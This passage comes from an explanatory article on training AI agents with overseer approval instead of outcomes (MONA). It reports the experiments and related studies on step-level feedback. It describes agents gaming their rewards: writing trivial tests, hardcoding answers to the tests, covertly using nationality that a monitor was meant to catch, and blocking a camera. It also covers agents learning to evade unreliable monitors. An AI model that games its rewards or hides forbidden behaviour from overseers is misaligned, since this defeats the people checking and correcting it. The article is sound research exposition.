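The proof also assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't cover an action that raises only its own rating, such as an email persuading the owner that emails like it are excellent. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing it. Pressing then has an average rating of 0.1 + 10p, while painting stays at 0.9, so training makes pressing more common if p is above 0.08 and rarer if p is below it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds whenever the agent is unlikely enough to try such actions,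 but did not prove it.

### How well the agent can do

If approval replaces all later rewards, the agent's performance depends on what the ratings measure. Suppose the owner could finish the job herself from any situation s, and let V(s) be the average total reward she would collect. Suppose also that her approval of a step, A, equals the average V of the situation it leads to. The agent's objective, the immediate reward r plus A, is then the average total reward if the agent takes one step and the owner does the rest.

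The owner's usual step is one of the agent's options and is worth V(s), so the best-rated step is worth at least V(s). The same reasoning applies to the next step, and the agent can replace the owner one step at a time:

V(s₁) ≤ E[r₁ + V(s₂)] ≤ E[r₁ + r₂ + V(s₃)] ≤ … ≤ E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The last expression is the agent's total reward over all T steps, leaving out the discount for simplicity. The agent therefore does at least as well as the owner from every starting point. This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, which Farquhar and colleagues apply to MONA.

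For example, suppose the owner always gives a car a quick wash and brushes on one coat, for a result worth 4. Sanding the car first would raise this to 6, and a second coat on the sanded car would raise it to 8. Renting a spray gun would lead to a result worth 10 if somebody used it, but the owner would leave it in its box and brush on one coat as usual, for a result worth 3 after the rental fee. Her ratings for the first step are therefore 4 for washing, 6 for sanding and 3 for renting. The agent sands the car, then applies two coats, for a result worth 8, whereas an agent that imitated her would get 4. But the approval-based agent never rents the spray gun, because renting improves the result only if somebody then uses the gun, and she wouldn't.

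If she instead rated each step by the result of continuing optimally from there, renting would get a 10 and the agent would do the best possible job. Farquhar and colleagues prove this too, and describe it as showing that MONA *can* find an optimal policy for any task if the approval is good enough.

"Optimal" here means optimal according to the reward as written, and that reward can be flawed. With the camera in the garage, the best continuation after fitting pink bulbs is to switch on the lights and collect 40. An overseer whose ratings perfectly predicted that reward would approve of the bulbs, so the agent would fit them. The owner's own V has the same problem if she would switch on the lights anyway to see what she was doing. Approval prevents this only if she rates the bulbs by whether they help to paint cars, not by what the camera will count. The conditions that guarantee high reward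 can therefore conflict with the reason for using approval.

These theorems are consistent with Christiano's claim, in his essay on Arbital, that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, even though the agent in the example earns twice as much as the owner. The limit is on what the owner can judge, and people can often recognise better work than they do. She knows that a sanded car looks better but never bothers to sand one. The agent still takes no step that she would rate below another.

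The theorem also assumes that the user judges with unusual accuracy. In chess, V would be Hugh's true chance of winning from each position if he played on himself. Hugh doesn't know those chances, and if he did, he could use them to play better. The guarantee doesn't hold if the ratings are inaccurate. An owner who wrongly rated the spray gun at 7, and then approved of leaving it in its box, would get a result worth 3, less than she would get without an agent.

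Christiano also wrote that if Hugh could think in depth about each of the billions of small decisions Arthur makes every second, the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh. The limit applies to each decision separately, so a long series of them can produce something Hugh could not have planned.

### The bridge

So far the agent has known what rating each step would get. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur doesn't know what rating crossing would get, because the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur crosses, because crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and not crossing has an expected rating of 0.01.

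Suppose Hugh instead gives a rating of −L for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99 − 0.01L, and Arthur stays put if this is less than 0.01, which requires L to be more than 98. A rating of −10 or even −90 would not be enough.

The required penalty is so large because this scheme also punishes caution severely. Staying put gets 0 if the bridge was sound, the same rating as any other mistake. Suppose Hugh lowers the rating for needless caution by only c, from 1 to 1 − c. Staying put then has an expected rating of 1 − 0.99c, and Arthur stays if

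1 + L > 99c

The left side is how much worse crossing is than staying put when the bridge is unsound. The right side is 99 times the penalty for needless caution, because the bridge is 99 times as likely to be sound. At c = 0.1, L must be more than 8.9. At c = 0.01, L can be 0, so Hugh doesn't need negative ratings. This is Christiano's second remedy, in which Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes and Arthur supplies the probabilities.

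Christiano's first remedy is for Hugh to rate actions by how good they were given what Arthur knew. Suppose a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, and Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing. Given what Arthur knows, crossing is as bad as ten delays, so Hugh gives 1 for staying put and 0 for crossing, even if Hugh knows the bridge is sound. Arthur can predict these ratings without knowing anything more about the bridge. But Hugh has to know how uncertain Arthur is, which Christiano says is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

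The first remedy fails if Hugh wrongly thinks Arthur has checked the bridge. The second becomes impractical for very rare disasters. If the chance of collapse were one in a million and ratings had to stay between 0 and 1, the penalty for needless caution would have to be about a millionth of the scale, which is more precise than any human rater can be.

The original scheme also discourages Arthur from asking Hugh about the bridge, which is the most sensible action. Hugh already knows whether crossing or staying is best, so he never considers asking the best action and always gives it 0. Under the first remedy, asking can get a 1 because it is the best action given what Arthur knows.

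### Whose decision theory

Rating an action whose outcome is uncertain requires a rule for calculating its expected value, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examines what happens when the overseer and the agent follow different rules.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if he expected it to take both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents. It values the closed box alone at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause.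 It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the open box always adds $1,000.

Oesterheld considers an overseer who rates an action by the expected value of its results, and an agent that maximises the expected rating. Each can use causal or evidential decision theory, which gives four combinations. He shows that what the overseer looks at determines whose theory guides the agent's choice.

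If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, her decision theory makes no difference, because she only has to report the amount. The agent has to predict that amount when it chooses, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, her decision theory determines what the agent does. An evidential overseer rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. These ratings depend only on the action, so causal and evidential agents alike take one box. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there rates taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000, so either kind of agent takes both boxes.

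Once the agent has taken both boxes, a causal overseer agrees that the closed one is probably empty, so she estimates the winnings at about $101,000. But if she uses such estimates as ratings, the agent will learn to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To teach it to take both, she has to give ratings that she knows are poor estimates of the money.

Approval in the strict sense, given without seeing the results, belongs to the second case. This supports Christiano's argument that an act-based agent can recover from a bad decision rule, since the agent's own rule makes no difference when its rating depends only on its action. But the overseer's rule then matters a great deal, and the agent will copy it even if it is bad. If designers want to leave such questions to the overseer, Oesterheld advises having her assign ratings before she observes anything new about the world, although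 this makes the ratings less accurate and may slow learning. If she looks at both the action and the results, designers have to make sure that she and the agent follow the same decision rule.

His proofs assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and they cover only single decisions by an agent that has finished learning. He left open which theory, if either, describes how current reinforcement learning algorithms choose. The question could matter in practice because software is easy to copy. An agent deciding whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself faces much the same problem as one choosing boxes when faced with a good predictor of its choice.

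## Training experiments with approval in place of outcomes

The theorem on control incentives covers only what training rewards, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what trained agents do. They used three tasks that each contain a multi-step hack. Two use a language model and take two steps. The third is a gridworld with episodes of up to 50 steps.

In the two language-model tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same feedback after each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first. These experiments therefore mainly test the effect of short-sighted training. They provide less evidence about approval because the "overseer" was a language model applying a fixed scoring guide.

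### Writing tests, then code

The first task represents situations where people rely on an agent to help measure its own work. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a programming problem in ordinary English and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes a program to solve the problem.

A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests from 0 to 1. It checks whether each test has a valid input and the right answer, but not whether the ten tests cover the problem well. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The agent can therefore do well by writing correct tests that are very easy to pass.

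Ordinary training taught the agent to do this. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list of numbers, the agent wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always gave the same answer. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The ordinarily trained agents earned more measured reward, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that the agents never saw. The MONA agents earned less measured reward, but their programs did better on those tests.

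An example with invented scores illustrates why the methods diverge. Suppose the program passes 60% of the tests when they are varied and all of them when they are easy. Both sets of tests are correct, so each earns the full 0.1 for the first step, and the program then earns up to 1 for the share of tests it passes. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so writing varied tests is worth 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and writing easy ones is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA counts only the first step's score when rewarding that step, so either choice is worth 0.1.

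MONA therefore gave the agent no incentive to write varied tests either. The agent probably wrote them because the model already tended to, and training did nothing to discourage this. Under both methods, the agent tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. If the model had tended to write easy tests from the start, this approval signal would not have corrected it.

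Google had already trained the model heavily on similar problems, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, ordinary training still produced the hack, but the agent learned nothing new from MONA. MONA's improvement on the separate tests may therefore come mostly from the agent recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed. The difference between MONA and ordinary training is better evidence, since both started from the same prompt.

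### Reviewing loan applications

In the second task, the agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It accepts or rejects the application after reading only the summary. A separate model checks the summary for mentions of nationality, including indirect ones, and reduces the reward if it finds any.

Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that cheating would earn more reward. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed 30% of the labels at random and gave all the "accept" applicants one nationality and all the "reject" applicants another. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so an agent that ignores nationality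 can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The MONA agents ended up close to this limit. The ordinarily trained agents went well beyond it, which they could do only by using nationality, yet the check almost never reduced either group's reward. The researchers then changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the label. The ordinarily trained agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' performance barely changed. The researchers ran each method five times.

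An accident in one experiment suggests that the check's penalty for openly mentioning nationality was not what led the agent to use it covertly. The researchers reversed the sign of the check's reward by mistake, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, and the result was much the same. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality and so rarely did so during training. Developers may therefore get covert use of forbidden information even if they never punish its open use.

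The researchers also tested whether the hack needed two steps by having an untrained copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the agent had little advantage over the copy, so the hack didn't depend much on coordination between its two steps. Later, the agent found a better version that relied on its own second step. MONA prevented both versions because the decision didn't affect the reward for the summary.

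### Blocking a camera

The third task takes place on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera watching the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The designers want it to push in one box, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and this hack takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 for the intended route and 1.75 for the hack.

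The researchers calculated the approval ratings instead of collecting them from people. They worked out the best strategy for what they really wanted, and used the future reward that this strategy would collect from each position as the rating. They then added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked, from one (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary training).

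With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could do the task well without blocking the camera at some planning horizons.

Designers of real systems would have trouble finding those horizons. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further it could look ahead without learning the hack. Designers don't know how complicated the easiest hack is in a real system, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making a conservative guess.

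With approval removed altogether, the agent had to look further ahead to achieve anything, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits the idea that short-sightedness makes the agent safe while approval makes it competent. It also means very unreliable approval can be less safe than none.

The researchers tested whether MONA worked only because its agents rarely came across the hack. They took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera in about as many training steps as a new network needed to learn the task. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because it shows MONA removing a hack that an agent already uses. However, the test used perfect approval, which a human overseer would not provide.

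### When approval comes from simulated outcomes

Asking an overseer to judge every step takes a lot of work, so a designer might prefer to simulate the rest of the task and use the result as the rating. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which did not learn during the experiment, read each summary and made a decision. They used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval rating.

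The agent started hacking again, learning to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality, even though the frozen model never saw the original application. Freezing the second model had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later step, but not its incentive to influence the frozen model. The causal diagram again had a chain of arrows from the summary, through the decision, to the score. By contrast, when the rating depended only on whether the summary discussed nationality, the agent gained nothing by passing the information on.

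Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies each one, with invented ratings, to the garage example from the last section. In that example, a camera counts cars that look pink, and the agent can install pink bulbs before it turns on the lights.

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | Rating for fitting pink bulbs |
|---|---|
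| 1. She predicts how she would finish the job herself after this step | Low, because bulbs don't help her paint |
| 2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does | Low, because she can't see how bulbs help |
| 3. She asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | High if the predictor forecasts the camera's count |
| 4. She finishes the job herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | High if she switches on the lights to see what she is doing |
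| 5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator | High if the simulator includes the camera |
| 6. The agent finishes the job in reality, and she does the same calculation as ordinary training | High, because this is ordinary training |

The first method is very restrictive, since the overseer approves only of steps she could build on herself. The second lets her approve of a plan she understands but couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they classify the approval in their main experiments as this kind.

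The third method looks safer than it is because nobody observes an outcome. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet that the agent will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward. More accurate predictions therefore don't always make approval safer, because the overseer also has to understand why a step is supposed to be good.

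The loan experiment illustrates the fourth method, with the frozen model in the overseer's place. Under this method, an agent can carry out the first half of a hack and nudge the overseer into completing it. The fifth method prevents only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator. Apart from the loan experiment, the ranking is supported only by argument, and Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test the whole range of methods in a realistic setting.

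The overseer can still see some results. In a discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Rohin Shah recommended that when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this would be safe and prevent many silly mistakes. In the garage, the owner could look at the bulbs in their sockets but not at the camera's count after the lights came on.

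The agent can also explain its reasons before the overseer rates a step. This would help her recognise a good step she hadn't thought of, but it makes single-step hacking more likely, because the agent can earn a higher rating with a misleading explanation.

### A learned overseer

The approval in the gridworld came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with ratings from a learned model. He also analysed the results that the original team had released:

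| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the numbers in the first two rows from the original team's files and did not repeat the full training, so they are not an independent replication. They do quantify the contrast that Farquhar and colleagues reported.

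Heath's overseer consisted of two simple models. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The rating was the first probability minus the second.

None of Heath's runs with a learned overseer returned to frequent hacking, but they lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he tried most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent, or might bring the hacking back. Heath worked alone and disclosed that AI agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments.

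The learned overseer was also trained to recognise the hack directly, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer can't recognise. Even a long and successful run with this overseer would therefore test an easier problem.

### Small tasks with a built-in temptation

Farquhar and colleagues built all three tasks so that a multi-step hack would earn more reward than honest work, and the two language-model tasks have only two steps. They write in their summary that they went to a lot of trouble to make the hacking appear with simple training and to make it easy to see. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, because the test needs hacking that occurs when the remedy is absent. But the experiments don't measure how often such hacks occur in ordinary training, or how much MONA reduces performance on tasks that have no such hack.

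A fourth experiment failed to produce a lasting hack for MONA to prevent, so its result was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to share out the wins and keep prices low, while MONA would leave them competing. But the agents competed under both methods. Those under ordinary training sometimes tried to cooperate, and earned more when they did, but never did so consistently.

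One reader of Farquhar and colleagues' summary asked for tests on tasks that had not been chosen for being hackable. The researchers replied that they would like to see this too. They had tried more realistic settings early on, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. By the time they replied, the core team had moved on to other projects.

Another reader asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself. If so, MONA would need extra training to get the same behaviour. The reply was that performance on the true aim rose during training in both language-model tasks, although the agent and the overseer were the same model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, according to the reply, the prompt in the coding task made the agent worse than its overseer at the start. The loan agent also learned from rewards for correct decisions,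 as well as from the overseer's judgement.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and one appeared in the coding task. In some runs, the agent wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers had to deal with this hack in the usual way, by adjusting the reward. Such programs were long, and only a penalty on length kept them from being the best strategy under the final reward.

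A third reader worried that an agent with more steps would learn to impress its judges without doing anything useful. Shah thought this unlikely for a fairly weak agent, such as one booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of it opening the menu page by mistake, but she would then approve of it going back, and she probably wouldn't repeat her mistake right away. The agent would waste a few clicks and still book the table. This argument works well when the overseer can recognise a mistake soon after it happens, but it is less reassuring for a stronger agent on a long research project, where a useless step may look promising for weeks.

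*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in gridworlds designed to reveal unsafe behaviour. Training on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made it worse. The paper suggests that standard changes to how training assigns credit to steps may not solve the problem. It did not test MONA, which changes credit assignment much more drastically, but the same gridworlds could be used to do so.

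### Move 37

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than agents from ordinary training, because only ordinary training tries to maximise total reward. In the coding task this was an advantage, since the extra reward came from easy tests. But when the reward measures exactly what people want, earning less of it means performing worse.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move badly in advance, and MONA would then have trained AlphaGo not to play it. This kind of discovery would therefore be difficult or impossible under MONA.

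A MONA agent can still do better work than its overseer, as the agent that sanded the car did, but it probably misses plans whose value becomes clear only afterwards.

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a strange move that wins games must be good. When the reward may be wrong, a strange plan that earns a lot of it could be a discovery or a hack, and people may not be able to tell which. Suppose a discovery would be worth 10 more than the usual plan, and a hack 100 less. Allowing the strange plan is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hack is below about 9%, and somebody would have to estimate that chance without understanding the plan.

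Whether such plans are worth giving up therefore depends on the task. Ordinary training works better for a board game or a proof that a computer can check, because the score is hard to fake. MONA is more attractive for work where the measure of success is vague and a hidden failure would be very harmful.

### Advice on using it

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and thought it might be necessary for those systems, though not sufficient. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. Those systems did fairly low-stakes work, and the researchers thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, so they advised more monitoring first.

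Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. If a developer trains an agent against an unreliable monitor, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. They compare this to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent has less reason to disguise a harmful plan, because the disguise doesn't make its current step look more useful to the overseer.

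The team's advice depended on how much hacking there was at the time. In the early 2025 discussion, they said there was little serious reward hacking and even less of the multi-step kind. By April 2026, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* was describing agents that exploit their surroundings and deceive their evaluators over several steps, which weakens one reason for waiting. The survey lists MONA as a possible remedy but adds no new test of it, and how much MONA reduces performance on realistic tasks is still unknown.

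Some new training methods for agents give feedback on individual steps but base it on outcomes. *TRACE* (2026) rewards a step in a long search if the step makes the correct answer easier for a reference model to predict, and also rewards the final answer. On one benchmark, an agent did better after 160 training steps with this method than after 200 with a reward for the final answer alone. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks after intermediate steps and gives credit for progress.

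These methods help an agent learn which steps led to success, which is a different problem from MONA's. They assume that the measure of success is sound. In the garage, a check like ProCredit's would count the pink cars after every step, so the agent would get credit for 40 cars as soon as it switched on the lights.

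## Studies of feedback on steps

Approval-based training depends on the quality of the ratings. Most comparisons between feedback on steps and feedback on results come from mathematics, where a language model writes out its reasoning line by line and each line counts as a step. Evidence on how people rate actions comes from experiments with virtual dogs, robots and shopping assistants.

### School word problems

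In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and, among the problems it got right, how often its reasoning contained a mistake. In one problem about face masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer.

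Annotators saw a problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data, which came from annotators who often disagreed with others or from ambiguous problems, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained one reward model (a model that predicts ratings) on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right.

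Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem. In the first two rows below, the final answer was the most common one. In the other rows, a reward model helped choose the final answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then choice by a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
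| Imitation, then choice by a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the final-answer reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step-label reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The methods in the first two rows gave wrong answers at similar rates, although the second needed only a final answer for each question instead of a full worked solution. An outcome-based reward was therefore enough if only the answer mattered, but the second method produced faulty reasoning much more often.

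The last row is the closest to an approval-directed agent. At each point, the system generated 96 possible next steps, took the one with the highest predicted rating and continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the results. It did about as well as a model trained with the final-answer reward model. Any difference between the two is too small to detect, because the 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 7.1% if one were enough.

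The final-answer reward model did well because it had largely learned to judge steps. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics a mistake in the working usually makes the answer wrong. In the garage example, fitting pink bulbs improves the camera's count, so a reward model trained on that count would learn to favour fitting them.

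### Eight hundred thousand labels

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Working at OpenAI, they used versions of GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH, and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. When the model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

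On recent school and competition exams in science and mathematics, the step-label model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were the same and only the labels differed. The large step-label model labelled the solutions in place of humans. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data.

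They explain the difference from the earlier study mainly by scale, since they had about 80 times as many step labels. In their smaller experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels pulled ahead as their number grew. (They also describe the earlier study as finding that step feedback needed less data, although Uesato and colleagues reported that outcome feedback needed less labelling.)

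Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well on these ratings. Their result therefore shows that step labels help pick out good finished work, but not that the ratings stay reliable under such training. They argued that step feedback makes AI safer without making it perform worse, but acknowledged that nobody knew how far this would extend beyond mathematics.

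The labellers in both studies also had help that a garage owner would not have. Uesato and colleagues gave their labellers a correct solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. The labellers could check work against a known result, which is easier than judging whether a step will turn out well.

### Correct, useful and approved

A step is correct if it contains no mistake, useful if it improves the chance of finishing the job well, and approved if the overseer rates it highly. These usually go together in a maths problem, but they can easily come apart in the garage:

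| Step | Correct | Useful | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how much paint a car needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work out the same amount a fifth time | Yes | No | No |
| Take the right paint from the neighbour's shed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell the owner, wrongly, that the cheap paint is weatherproof | No | No | Yes, if she believes it |

Lightman and colleagues found that correct steps aren't always useful. They told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable, and positive if it also made progress. In an early phase of the project, labellers built up solutions one step at a time, continuing from a neutral step if no positive one was available. They often ended up with long runs of reasonable steps that hardly advanced the solution.

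Yet the reward model was best at scoring finished solutions when neutral steps counted as positive. This makes sense, because a finished solution has already made its progress and only needs checking for mistakes. An agent choosing its next step also needs to know whether the step is useful, and if it learns only from ratings of correctness, it has no reason to stop recalculating the paint.

### Training on answers a program can check

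*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, gives three reasons for not using step-level reward models in its main training on reasoning:

- it is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps;
- a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it uses computing power and complicates the process.

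DeepSeek instead rewarded an early version of the model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for the right format. A program could check the answers to maths problems and run tests on code. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek argued that making a model follow human patterns of reasoning might stop it from finding better ones, much as approval might have stopped AlphaGo from playing its 37th move.

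This is consistent with the findings of Lightman and colleagues, who tested step-level reward models for choosing among finished answers. DeepSeek agreed that they are good at this, but rejected them for large-scale training, where the model being trained has many opportunities to find their mistakes. Its worry about reward hacking also applied to learned reward models that score only the final answer.

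However, rewarding only the answer left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also still needed learned models of human preferences for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

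Other researchers quickly began training models on checkable answers, often calling this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". By May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had surveyed attempts to reproduce R1, and it still described step-level rewards as a direction worth exploring.

### What step-level reward models are used for now

Later work supports some of DeepSeek's concerns. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write more and more "thinking" steps without solving the problem, because training added up the ratings of all its steps. In other runs, the model put everything into one very long step, or wrote meaningless text that still got high ratings. The paper proposes scoring a solution by its worst step instead of the total, and adding a reward for verified final answers. Even with both changes, a run collapsed after 365 training steps when the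 researchers doubled the weight on step ratings.

The ratings can also be unreliable on unfamiliar problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step-level reward models usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

*VeriGate* (2026) notes that step-level reward models help a system learn which steps mattered, but that a model trained mainly on their ratings can exploit their flaws. They are therefore safest when used to check work or supplement another reward. *BioPRM* (2026) applies such models to laboratory protocols in biology and cites similar work in medicine and other sciences.

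People may not need to supply all the step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to examine a solution and predict whether its final answer is right, and rewards it only for that prediction. The model also gets better at judging steps, much like the final-answer reward model of 2022. But this works because the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right. If the camera in the garage counts white cars under pink light as pink, a model trained this way learns that fitting the pink bulbs was a good step.

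*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when agents use tools, it often isn't clear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate its value from what eventually happened. *TRACE* and *ProCredit*, described at the end of the last section, also depend on results. Such estimates measure how much a step contributed to the final score, not whether anybody would have approved of it in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues don't count them as approval.

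*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead uses ordinary code to check that each step fits a declared specification. An agent can't pass this check through flattery, and nobody has to label any steps. In the garage, the code could check that a purchase order contains a real product code and a price, but not whether the owner wants to spend the money.

### Training a virtual dog

People who rate an action often judge whether it is an improvement. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing any green squares. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

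The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. On its first two walks, some participants saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants rated its first step as follows:

| Earlier behaviour | Average rating | Median rating |
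|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step got praise from people who had seen a bad dog and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues represent this with the advantage function:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. An action therefore gets a positive rating if it is better than what the learner normally does.

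When people rate a step against what they expect the agent to do, old ratings can mislead an agent that stores them. Suppose a car is worth 2 if the agent paints it dirty, 5 if it washes it first and 9 if it sands it first. When the agent usually paints dirty cars, the owner rates washing at 5 − 2 = 3. Later the agent always sands, and the owner rates sanding at 9 − 9 = 0 because she has come to expect it. An agent that compares these two ratings will go back to washing. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with a real robot in which an older method, TAMER, could unlearn good behaviour because it did not allow for praise fading in this way.

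Their own method, COACH, uses each rating to make the action more or less likely, then discards it. A rating of 0 leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the owner can stop praising the agent once it sands every car. They used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from images in Minecraft. An approval-directed agent could also avoid the problem by asking the owner to compare washing and sanding directly, because her expectations would then affect both ratings equally.

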